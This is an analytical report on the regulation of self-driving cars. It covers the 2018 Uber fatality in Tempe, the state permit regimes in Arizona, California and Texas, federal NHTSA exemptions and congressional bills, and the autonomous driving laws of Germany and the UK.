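The driver's inattention was foreseeable. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it improves. Researchers call this automation complacency. This driver had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber banned phones and pointed a camera at her, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them.

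### The board's findings and what came of them

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its safety drivers, and too little protection against complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. The board listed two other factors last: the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

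This ranking covers what caused the crash. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, though prosecutors later charged the safety driver. The order of the causes can also mislead readers about how to prevent the next crash. A regulator cannot make every safety driver pay attention, but before testing starts it can ask the company what it will do when a driver is inattentive.

The board recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for handling crashes and inattentive safety drivers, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. It also recommended that NHTSA make the voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and check whether the safeguards in them were good enough. It asked Uber to finish its formal system for managing safety. By then, 16 companies had sent NHTSA a self-assessment,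 while California had issued 62 permits for tests with a safety driver.

NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter of 6 March 2020, saying that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and that the voluntary approach was "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. The first point had some force, since a compulsory report is of limited use if nobody knows how to judge it. But the board had also asked about simpler matters, such as how companies monitored safety drivers, which an agency could assess without a scientific measure of how well the software drove. Jennifer Homendy, a board member, had already complained that NHTSA "put technology advancement here before saving lives", according to AZPM, Arizona's public broadcaster. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a later overview, gives closing dates for the recommendations to Uber and the state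 administrators but none for the two to NHTSA.

Arizona punished Uber but did not change the state's testing rules. Governor Ducey suspended the company's tests on 26 March 2018, a week after Uber had halted them itself. That October he set up a research institute to advise on policy. When the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, any other company could still test in Arizona as Uber had done.

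In 2021 Arizona's legislature put much of the March 2018 order into law. The bill passed 59 to 0 in the House and 26 to 1 in the Senate, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' official summary, *HB 2813*. Before operating cars without a driver, companies must still submit a written statement, and now also a plan for how police should deal with the cars, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*. The NTSB had recommended expert review, but the statement is only the company's own declaration, and the requirement does not cover the kind of test that killed the woman in Tempe.

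### What a Californian permit would have caught

Uber could probably have met California's conditions for testing with a safety driver. The state required special training, and Uber gave its safety drivers three weeks of it, including exercises with motorised dummies that stepped into the car's path. California also required earlier tests in controlled conditions, which Uber had done, and active monitoring by the safety driver, which Uber's own rules required. The conditions the NTSB listed did not include a second person in the car, regular checks of the camera recordings, or leaving the manufacturer's emergency braking on. The DMV could offer a permit within 72 hours, so it was also unlikely to examine the braking software closely.

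Uber's own operations provide better evidence. At the time of the crash, Uber was again testing in San Francisco, where it needed a permit, and all its Volvos ran the same software. So the California permit had not made Uber fix the way its cars tracked pedestrians or remove the one-second delay.

The permit would have given Arizona regular reports of how often safety drivers intervened, which might have led officials to ask why Uber's cars needed so much help. However, California's reports came only once a year and have other flaws.

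Pennsylvania's rules would have come closer to preventing the crash. The state had no guidance for tests when Uber began driving in Pittsburgh, but in July 2018 it asked companies to explain how they would handle inattentive safety drivers. For tests above 25 mph, companies also had to put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone safety driver enhanced training. Uber's car in Tempe was going much faster than 25 mph with one person inside. But Pennsylvania wrote this guidance partly in response to the Tempe crash, so it isn't evidence of what a prudent state would have required beforehand.

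The evidence that leadership rhetoric caused Arizona's lack of a permit is mixed. Ducey was already trying to attract the industry in 2015, but his public contest with California came more than a year after the order. However, officials cited that contest in connection with a specific rule, and the transport department's statement about permits is unusually direct evidence of a link.

Comparison with other states weakens the case that leadership rhetoric kept Arizona from requiring a testing permit. In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing, many of them probably because they had never considered the matter rather than because they were competing. States normally started without a permit requirement. Arizona also had dry, warm weather and a governor who disliked regulation generally, and either could have attracted Uber without any talk of beating California. Leadership rhetoric therefore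 better explains why Arizona advertised its lack of a permit than why it lacked one. Rhetoric may also help explain why the state didn't introduce a permit after the crash, despite a detailed recommendation to do so, although NHTSA turned down similar advice and wasn't competing with California.

The rhetoric probably affected safety less than the sequence of events suggests. Uber's safeguards were already poor when it came to Arizona, and a California permit did not force it to improve them. But under Arizona's approach, nobody in the state government was responsible for asking about Uber's safeguards.

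### Did other states follow Arizona down?

There is little evidence that states with permits weakened them or that companies left for states without them, as we would expect if competition had pushed standards down across the country. California had 20 permit holders besides Uber when Uber left in 2016, and had approved 62 permits by January 2019. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied for one. The state asked each company for more documents or clarification before approving its application, and all six put two people in their cars. State officials told the NTSB that companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. Companies that hope to sell rides to the public have reason to want a credible regulator's approval.

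Competition from Arizona may have put some pressure on California to allow cars with nobody inside. Arizona had allowed them since 2015, and California added rules for them in April 2018. But California set stricter requirements, including continuous remote monitoring and extensive earlier testing in conditions like those on the planned roads. More than a year later, only Waymo had a California permit for driverless testing, and it had not yet begun driverless tests under it.

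Texas has since become stricter. A 2017 law let companies operate driverless cars there without a state permit. In 2025 the legislature passed *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires state authorisation for commercial driverless services. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, so it was in force when Tesla's Cybercab began service in Austin that September.

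The new Texas authorisation requires little of a company. The company declares that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a safe state if the driving system fails, that they comply with federal law, and that they have state registration, insurance and a recording device. It must also certify that it has given the state police a plan for emergency crews. The authorisation is free and does not expire. Much of this resembles Arizona's written statement, so Texas has moved from requiring no permission to requiring a form of self-declaration, rather than a review like California's. A test car with a safety driver still needs no authorisation, so the Texas law would not have covered Uber's 2018 tests either.

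The states differ more in what they can do once something goes wrong. On 5 November 2026, three cars from Waymo, the industry's leading company, drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 in California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the state's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

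The order restricted Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, as *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) noted, and it will stay in place until the company corrects the problems. The Highway 101 incident caused no collision or injury, as Waymo pointed out, but cars entering a closed lane where people are working are an obvious danger, and the DMV did not have to wait for someone to get hurt.

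The Texas DMV would have found it harder to act so quickly. It can restrict or suspend an authorisation if a vehicle is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury. But it must first notify the company and give it time to correct the problem. The company can then ask for a review and a hearing, and gets its authorisation back automatically if the hearing does not take place in time. Arizona's transport department must also follow a set procedure for most safety suspensions, which includes an early request for information, according to Justia's *2025 Arizona Revised Statutes* (2025). These steps protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they can leave a car on the road while officials and lawyers correspond.

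So far, California's order has not given states with looser rules a competitive advantage. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. Waymo said it was using the pause to evaluate its performance. A company that runs a similar service in many cities has good reason to fix a fault everywhere once one regulator has exposed it, so passengers in Arizona and Texas may benefit from a permit system that their own states chose not to build.

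## US federal exemptions and the attempt to override state rules

Arizona and Texas can let a car drive with nobody in it, but no state can excuse a vehicle from a federal safety standard. This limit hardly affects Waymo, whose cars have ordinary controls, but a robotaxi without pedals needs an exemption or a new standard, unless its maker certifies that it meets the existing ones, as Tesla did. Since April 2025 the Trump administration has made exemptions easier to get and begun rewriting the standards, and it has justified both by saying the US needs to lead. Meanwhile, Congress has debated whether to stop states from keeping driverless cars out.

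### Two kinds of exemption

A company needs an exemption under Part 555 of the federal regulations to charge for rides in a vehicle that fails a safety standard. NHTSA must find that the exemption is in the public interest. The ground Zoox relied on also requires the vehicle to be at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. An exemption on this ground lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, which is enough for a few cities.

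The exemption process can be slow. When NHTSA (2025) received Zoox's application, it explained that it may ask for more information before it invites public comments and then decides. General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise applied for an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received one, according to InsideEVs. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that one bill in Congress would make NHTSA decide within a year.

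The Automated Vehicle Exemption Program is quicker, but it covers only research and demonstrations. Until April 2025 it was open only to imported vehicles, so an American company could have put a non-compliant robotaxi on the road more easily by building it abroad. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy opened the programme to domestic vehicles in the same announcement in which he spoke of a race with China. Few rule changes match the rhetoric so closely. But the old preference for imports had no obvious safety purpose, and his department could have defended the change simply as equal treatment. The change affected safety mainly by letting more vehicles that fail a standard onto public roads, on terms that NHTSA sets.

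### How Zoox got permission to charge

Zoox first certified its own vehicle, as Tesla later did, and NHTSA investigated. In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation and granted Zoox a demonstration exemption under the newly widened programme, as Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Driverless Car Gets Clearance From Regulator* (2025) reported. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all federal standards, according to Just Auto. NHTSA limited the exemption to listed vehicles and barred Zoox from selling them or earning money from fares.

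Zoox then sought a Part 555 exemption from parts of eight standards. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) asked the public whether to grant it and on what conditions, and received more than a hundred comments. Covington lists Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the American Foundation for the Blind among the supporters, and trade unions among the critics. People who cannot drive, or who have lost relatives to drunk drivers, have reasons to want robotaxis that don't depend on whether China is ahead.

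NHTSA announced the exemption on 30 July 2026. The agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles in each of two years, or 5,000 in all. On the same day, NHTSA issued an interim rule that lets an exemption cover vehicles built before it was granted, and Zoox already had 105 such vehicles.

Carrier Management (2026) reported that the exemption requires Zoox to tell NHTSA about crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles run, and keep its remote operators in the United States, and bars it from selling vehicles to the public. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the software matures. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems.

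Critics attacked the decision from opposite sides. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, saw "a finger on the scale" in favour of mass deployment and said there was no evidence yet that the vehicles were safe. Her claim about evidence is too sweeping for the whole industry, since researchers have found lower crash rates for Waymo's cars, but those results are weak evidence about Zoox's software. The libertarian magazine Reason worried instead that NHTSA would shape its oversight around the first entrant and so protect it from rivals. Tesla launched the Cybercab without an exemption five weeks after the decision, so Zoox's head start has given it little advantage so far.

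The limits NHTSA described in its own decision are more troubling than either complaint. The agency wrote that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces a human driver, and that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA could therefore ask whether the robotaxi stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal, but not whether the software drives well enough overall.

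NHTSA nevertheless used the exemption's conditions to get some control over the software. Zoox, which asked for an exemption, now faces federal conditions on where and how its vehicles drive that neither Waymo nor Tesla faces. NHTSA expects that companies may no longer need exemptions for individual vehicles once it has rewritten the standards. If so, it would lose this means of setting conditions before launch.

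### What the old requirements were for

Whether rewriting the requirements is dangerous depends on whom each one protected. Some helped only the driver, while others protected passengers or people outside the car, sometimes by helping the driver.

| Standard | Whom it helps | What NHTSA proposed or planned by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gear display | The driver | Exempt vehicles without manual controls |
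| Windscreen wiping and defrosting | The driver, who needs a clear view | Exempt vehicles without manual controls |
| Tyre information label | Anyone who loads or services the vehicle | Put it on the left side, since there is no "driver's side" |
| Brakes | The pedal helps the driver; a short stopping distance protects everyone | Drop the pedal, keep the stopping distance |
| Mirrors and rear display | The driver, and through the driver anyone behind the car | Update announced |
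| Lamps | Other road users as well as the driver | Update announced |
| Sun visors and their warning labels | The driver's eyes, and front passengers who need airbag warnings | Update announced |

The Zoox exemption also covers parts of the standards on occupant protection, but Zoox probably needed relief from rules about where labels go rather than from crash protection requirements. NHTSA's plans for the occupant protection standards concern sun visors and warning labels, and NHTSA (2026) lists an airbag label among the documents Zoox submitted.

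NHTSA's brake proposal of June 2026 would remove the requirement for a hand or foot brake only for vehicles that no human will ever drive, which is a sensible limit. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance, in a test adapted to cars without a pedal. Driverless cars that keep manual controls would have to meet all the existing requirements. NHTSA had only proposed the change and was taking comments until 27 July, although the headline of Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) suggests that the pedal rule has gone.

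However, brakes prevent a crash only if they are applied in time. The old standard didn't need to test whether the driver would know when to brake, because a state had licensed the driver. NHTSA acknowledges that the timing of a driverless car's braking is "an independent question" that the proposal does not address. Uber's Volvo in Tempe would have passed a stopping-distance test, because its brakes worked and only the software prevented their use.

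Manual controls can also help people other than the driver. If a robotaxi stalls in front of a fire station, a firefighter may be able to get in and drive it away, but only if it has a steering wheel. Without these controls, the software and the company's remote staff have to handle every such situation correctly.

NHTSA has not granted every request to relax the rules. In April 2026 it postponed new seat-belt warnings for all cars until September 2028. But Covington reports that it refused to change the visual warnings for driverless vehicles with no driver's seat, because the request went beyond that rulemaking and the agency wanted more research. Passengers need belts whoever is driving, so this kind of rule should stay in place.

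The rewriting also had causes other than leadership rhetoric. An executive order of January 2025 requires federal agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulation. Under that order, NHTSA published 14 rules on one day in June 2026 that deleted obsolete text, including parts of the roof-strength standard, which are unrelated to robotaxis. NHTSA was also already working on driverless vehicles under President Biden, and in 2022 it adapted its occupant-protection standards to vehicles without driver's controls. The talk of a race with China probably made the rewriting faster and more prominent, but NHTSA would have had to do most of it eventually even without that talk.

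In June 2026 NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme for overseeing driverless cars that it had proposed in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary scheme too weak. These are fair reasons for dropping it, but NHTSA had no compulsory scheme ready to replace it.

### Congress and the states

Congress has been trying to settle these questions since before Duffy spoke of a race. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the first SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the cap on exemptions in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year and barred states from regulating how driverless cars are designed or perform. The full Senate never voted on a similar bill. The industry has wanted a higher cap and a single set of rules for years, and would want them even if it had no foreign rivals.

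In 2026 the bills' supporters put China near the front of their case. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, used the race with China to argue both for a new federal standard and against state rules. When he called a hearing for 4 February, his office cited "the race with China to lead the future of transportation technology" as a reason for a national safety standard, and blamed the patchwork of state laws for slowing companies down (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces February 4th Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles*). Cruz wanted to put the national framework into the coming highway bill, according to Transport Topics' *Cruz Advocates for National Autonomous Framework*.

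Six days later a House subcommittee took up a new SELF DRIVE Act, sponsored by Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican. The bill would make NHTSA require every maker to keep a "safety case", an argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles are safe. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) lists obeying local traffic law and responding to emergency vehicles and school buses among the abilities the safety case would have to cover. Makers could leave out steering wheels and brake pedals, and would have to report crashes.

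The bill, as quoted in Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), would bar a state from any rule that "prohibits in whole or in part" the manufacture or sale of a driverless vehicle if its maker "develops a safety case". The quoted words do not mention NHTSA approving the safety case. The bar's reach is also unclear. California's permits restrict where a company may operate a car, not whether it may sell one, so the state could argue that the bill does not affect them. A company would reply that restricting operation also restricts sales, because nobody buys robotaxis that cannot run.

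The subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted against this version, but still expected the parties to reach an agreement (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Democrats objected mainly to overriding the states too early (Legis1, *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*). Brooks (2026) had told the subcommittee that the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had "grave concerns" about an unnecessary assertion of federal authority. Two insurers' associations also asked senators to keep safety and the states' role central (Insurance Journal, *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades*, 2026). These opponents argued about evidence and state powers, while China came up mainly in the sponsors' arguments. Latta also presented his bill as a safety measure (Briceno,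 *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026).

The provisions in the 2026 bills that are most directly about China concern trade. The SELF DRIVE Act would have the Commerce Secretary review a rule that restricts Chinese and Russian technology in the supply chain for connected vehicles. A separate highway bill would stop the Department of Transportation and those it funds from buying lidar sensors from "countries of concern". These measures may help American manufacturers, but they don't require anyone to weaken a safety rule.

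The highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, has advanced more easily. The House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May. Its federal framework for driverless lorries includes a national standard requiring makers to show that a lorry drives at least as safely as a human. The bill would also require a person on board any lorry carrying dangerous goods and any vehicle carrying mainly children. It confirms that existing federal pre-emption of state rules on commercial vehicles extends to driverless ones. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) gives these details, though despite its title, only a committee had approved the bill. The lopsided vote suggests that Democrats can accept a federal framework with firm duties, but the bill also contains $580 billion for transport, which would win votes by itself.

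The proposal to raise the exemption cap had probably been dropped by May. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reported that a draft by House Energy and Commerce Committee chair Brett Guthrie would have raised the cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year. In May the committee passed Guthrie's Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 votes to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*, but Peters and colleagues found no major provisions on driverless vehicles in it.

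As of December 2026, the states still appear to have their powers. Fischer (2026) notes in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the Department of Transportation's strategy of 3 September, "America Leads", proposed no change to the division between federal and state authority. The SELF DRIVE Act seems to have gone no further than the subcommittee. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the highway bill, but if the Act has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

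### Emergency crews and driving tests

While the administration was loosening vehicle standards, it was also pressing companies over how their cars drive. On 8 July 2026 Morrison wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and told companies to focus on fixing it, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA planned to meet with the companies by the end of the month.

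The letter created no new rule, but NHTSA could follow it with recalls. After the letter, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles to update software that might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA granted Zoox the commercial exemption the same month, even as it was demanding repairs.

Concerns about driverless cars at emergency scenes have also led to calls for stricter national rules. In July Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require companies to run a 24-hour hotline for emergency crews and let officials digitally close an area to driverless cars. Waymo and San Francisco's mayor supported it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Waymo already did much of what the bill would require, so supporting it committed the company to little extra work.

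NHTSA's largest promise is to test how well driverless cars drive. Morrison said in July that the agency would identify and measure "behavioral competencies", and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). Officials have linked the leadership rhetoric to this stricter rule too. Duffy told a forum in March that he wanted the country to lead "on safety and on innovation", as Transport Topics reported, and his September strategy promised the first competency standards. Recalls and school-bus incidents explain the new interest in competence at least as well as the wish to lead.

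Such tests will be hard to write because American law requires vehicle standards to be objective, so that a maker can know for certain whether a car complies. It is much harder to write an objective test for how a car should behave near a burning building than for its stopping distance. The United Nations' global requirements for driverless cars, which the US delegation voted for in June, could offer a starting point, but they have no force in American law until NHTSA makes its own rule. They also rely on audits of a company's safety management, which may fit poorly with the demand for objective tests.

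By September, NHTSA had not published even the preliminary notice it plans to start with. It is funding a three-year, $5 million expert consortium to help, but if that work takes the full three years, it will end after the deadline Morrison set. The brake and windscreen changes are much simpler and could take effect long before then. In the meantime, a company could self-certify a car without pedals and launch it in a permissive state before any federal official had examined how it drives.

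Most of the rules the administration wants to delete are obsolete for a car with no human driver, and none of them tests driving ability, since no federal test of it has ever existed. But the rules currently give NHTSA a reason to examine some vehicles before launch, and the agency is removing them before it has a replacement. The loss would be greater if Congress also barred state rules before then. California could be unable to refuse a vehicle whose maker had written a safety case, even though NHTSA still had no driving test for it.

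## Permission to operate in Germany and the United Kingdom

Unlike the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom had to pass new laws before an empty car could enter ordinary service. Germany passed its law in 2021 and Britain in 2024, although much of the British Act is not yet in force. Ministers in both countries presented the laws as evidence of leadership, but the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted in October that no fully autonomous passenger service had launched in Europe.

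### Germany legislates before the cars are ready

Germany started with Level 3 systems. Since June 2017 it has allowed drivers to look away from the road while such a system is driving, according to the federal transport ministry (BMV). Carmakers then had to wait for a United Nations technical rule, which took effect in January 2021 and at first covered only motorway driving at up to 60 km/h. German officials had pushed for that rule, and later for a version covering speeds up to 130 km/h.

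Few drivers have benefited. *Autonomous driving in Germany* (Schwarzer) describes a Mercedes system that works on motorways at up to 95 km/h, but not at night or in rain, and comes with extras that together cost more than €11,000. *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026) reports that such systems were still scarce in September 2026.

An ethics commission also reported in 2017. Its members included former constitutional judges, engineers, ethicists and representatives of religious denominations. They held that a car must put human life above animals and property, and that in an unavoidable crash it must not choose between people by personal features such as age. They also rejected offsetting lives against each other, largely following the German Constitutional Court's position.

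Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 extended permission to Level 4. The cabinet adopted the draft in February, parliament passed it in May, and it took effect on 28 July. The BMV aimed for regular operations by 2022, but the ordinance setting out the detailed procedures took effect only on 1 July 2022.

### The approvals a German service needs

To run ten driverless minibuses between a suburb and a railway station, a bus company needs three approvals under the Act and its ordinance.

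1. **The vehicle.** The federal authority, the KBA, checks that the minibus can obey traffic law by itself, avoid accidents, and reach a safe stop when it cannot lawfully continue.
2. **The operating area.** The state authority decides whether this type of minibus may drive on these particular roads.
3. **Registration.** Each minibus must be registered for road use, like any other vehicle.

Kizilirmak points out that the company also needs a permit under passenger transport law because it carries paying passengers. None of the four approvals replaces another, so a company with an excellent vehicle may still have to wait for its route to be approved.

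The company must also provide a technical supervisor, who can approve manoeuvres and switch off the driving system. According to *Germany*, the Library of Congress' summary of the Act, this duty falls by default on the vehicle's registered keeper, who may delegate it. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly. If a delivery van blocks the only lane and the minibus could pass only by crossing a solid line, the minibus must stop safely instead of breaking the law. The supervisor can then approve a way round, which the minibus carries out itself. The minibus must also have a safeguard against instructions that would endanger other people.

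This arrangement avoids the main weakness of Uber's tests in Arizona, which relied on one bored person to watch the road. But a supervisor can help only if the system detects a problem. Uber's software never recognised the pedestrian in Tempe, and its alert came too late for a remote supervisor to act. The KBA therefore has to find such faults during vehicle approval.

Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, thinks the approvals overlap. Its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) argues that state authorities should check only whether the roads are suitable, and not assess the vehicle's abilities again. It also calls the full inspection every 90 days disproportionate, on the grounds that the cars monitor themselves continuously.

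Bitkom has a good case where two authorities require the same document, but a weaker one on the operating area, because a vehicle's ability depends partly on where it drives. A minibus that copes with a quiet suburb may have trouble at a tram junction, and the state authority is the first to consider the vehicle and the area together. Self-monitoring also detects only the faults that engineers thought to look for. The fixed 90-day interval between inspections may still be wrong, but choosing a better one would require data on how often inspections find faults.

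### European approval and its volume limit

A German approval under the 2021 Act applies only in Germany. A company that wants to sell the same vehicle in several countries would prefer EU type approval, which is valid throughout the Union. According to the German parliament's research service, Level 4 vehicles can so far get this approval only as a small series of up to 1,500. The European Commission justified the limit partly by saying that few vehicles would be available at first.

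The European limit is stricter than it looks beside the American ceiling of 2,500 exempted vehicles a year, because it applies to Level 4 vehicles whether or not they have a steering wheel. The American ceiling does not affect cars with ordinary controls, such as Waymo's.

The limit has probably not held anyone back yet, because nobody has had 1,500 such vehicles to sell in Europe. That may soon change. The Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026) reported that Volkswagen plans to begin series production of its driverless ID. Buzz in Hanover in 2027. A carmaker can justify a factory line more easily if it is allowed to sell more than a small series.

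The German rules may also have favoured established carmakers. The British trade association techUK complained in *UK Competitiveness in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2021) that only traditional car companies could apply for German type approval, even when another firm had developed the driving system. techUK represents technology firms, which would gain from being allowed to apply. But the complaint also concerns safety, since the company that wrote the software is best placed to explain it to a regulator.

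### What the German law has produced

Germany missed its 2022 target. Its driverless services were still mostly pilots in September 2026, while companies in the United States and China were running more than 8,000 commercial robotaxis in over 20 cities, according to Kizilirmak.

Testing is busier. Mobileye (2026), an Israeli supplier of driving systems, says that its product accounts for more than 60% of the Level 4 permits on the KBA's published list of valid test permits. AEE Mobility's *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA* reports that the Chinese company Momenta may test in urban areas throughout Germany without being limited to particular cities or routes. A shuttle called BumbleB received a new test permit as recently as November 2026 (idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026)). The law has therefore helped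 foreign suppliers to test in Germany. This is good for competition, but not quite what ministers implied when they advertised the law as a German first.

These permits may also give companies a reason to stay in the testing stage. Momenta can test throughout the country with one permit, but it would need approval for each operating area to run a regular service.

Analysts disagree about why regular services have not appeared. Schwarzer argues that the law is permissive and that the vehicles are the problem. Kizilirmak finds the long pilot stage understandable because the law deliberately puts testing and proof of safety before rapid growth. Both are probably right, but the vehicles seem to matter more. Volkswagen's driverless van is not yet in series production. Waymo, which has a working product, announced only in September 2026 that it would begin testing in Munich, with a public service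 planned for late 2027. If Waymo keeps to that timetable, the German approvals will have delayed it by little more than a year.

The rhetoric has changed from talk of being first to talk of catching up. The Bundestag's *Modellregionen autonomes und vernetztes Fahren* records that the governing coalition promised to make Germany a "lead market" and to help fund model regions. Auto Bild's *Autonomes Fahren*, an interview with the mobility professor Andreas Herrmann about when robotaxis would arrive, ran under a headline claiming that Germany had almost been left behind.

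### The ethicists' criticism

Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, welcomed the law but called it a proof of concept that parliament would have to revise. They noted that it mostly concerns companies and public transport rather than private owners, because maintenance is expensive and the legal questions are complex. The law also requires a stable mobile connection, which rules out many remote areas, although the government wanted people to try driverless vehicles "in particular in rural areas".

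Kriebitz and colleagues object mainly to how the Act handles unavoidable crashes. It bars a car from weighing people by "personal characteristics" but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a car that must hit either a jaywalker or someone crossing lawfully may take the jaywalker's conduct into account. The Act also does not clearly settle whether a car may hit one person to spare three. They argue that legislators should answer such questions because companies have no moral authority to do so.

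They are right about who should decide, but the gap has probably done little harm so far. They considered such cases unlikely while only a few vehicles operated in limited areas. In Tempe, the software failed to recognise a pedestrian, and no moral dilemma was involved. Engineers more often have to decide how to distribute small risks, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way. A ban on weighing personal characteristics gives them little help with that.

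Kriebitz and colleagues also identify a conflict between openness and security. The public needs information about how the cars perform, but attackers can use published technical details to find weaknesses. A regulator can reduce this conflict by publishing crash rates and keeping software details confidential.

### Britain's permissive testing code

Britain has been much less strict about testing with a safety driver than about empty cars. Since 2015 companies have tested under a code of practice that is not legally binding. They need no special permit, according to *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from a transport department official. They must obey existing traffic law, insure the vehicle, and have a licensed person ready to take control. Under the code, they should also train that person and write a safety case, but they do not need official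 approval for either.

Britain's approach is closer to Arizona's in 2015 than to California's. After a crash, a British court may consider whether the company followed the code, which gives companies a reason to take it seriously. But Uber's car in Tempe had a safety driver, so it would have needed no special permit in Britain, just as it needed none in Arizona. Ministers were already promising that Britain would lead on driverless cars when they adopted this approach, but they did not have to repeal anything because the code relies on existing laws.

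### A slower law with a higher threshold

In 2018 the Law Commissions, independent bodies that recommend legal reforms for England and Wales and for Scotland, began reviewing how the law should treat driverless vehicles. One problem was that taxi licensing relies heavily on checking the driver. The Commissions warned that without new legislation, driverless passenger services "may either be banned or entirely unregulated". The Department for Transport later used those words to justify its permits.

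While this review was under way, techUK warned that Britain risked "falling behind" Germany and France, which had already adopted national rules. In the same paper, it used this fear to argue for a timetable and a complete legal framework, and against a possible safeguard, the Law Commissions' proposed cap on the number of driverless vehicles.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two roles. An authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator deals with problems during journeys without a human driver. If a driverless taxi in Leeds runs a red light because its software misread the signal, the authorised company answers to the regulator. If the taxi breaks down in a bus lane, the operator must notice and respond. One company may hold both roles.

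The Act also requires safety principles that aim to make roads safer overall and vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The bill that ministers introduced in the House of Lords in November 2023 included only the first aim. Under that version, a fleet could have qualified while driving worse than a careful person, if it replaced even worse drivers. Members of the Lords wanted a clearer standard in the law itself, and the government added the second aim.

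That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is still hard to measure, because crash statistics cover all drivers and a regulator has to estimate how often the careful ones crash. The wording also leaves open whether excellent driving on motorways may make up for poor driving near schools.

Ministers plan to answer such questions in a Statement of Safety Principles. They published a draft on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). The final principles will guide the first authorisation of a vehicle, the monitoring of vehicles in use, and an annual review of how driverless vehicles perform (Osborne Clarke, *UK accelerates autonomous vehicle deployment*, 2025).

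### Bringing the passenger pilots forward

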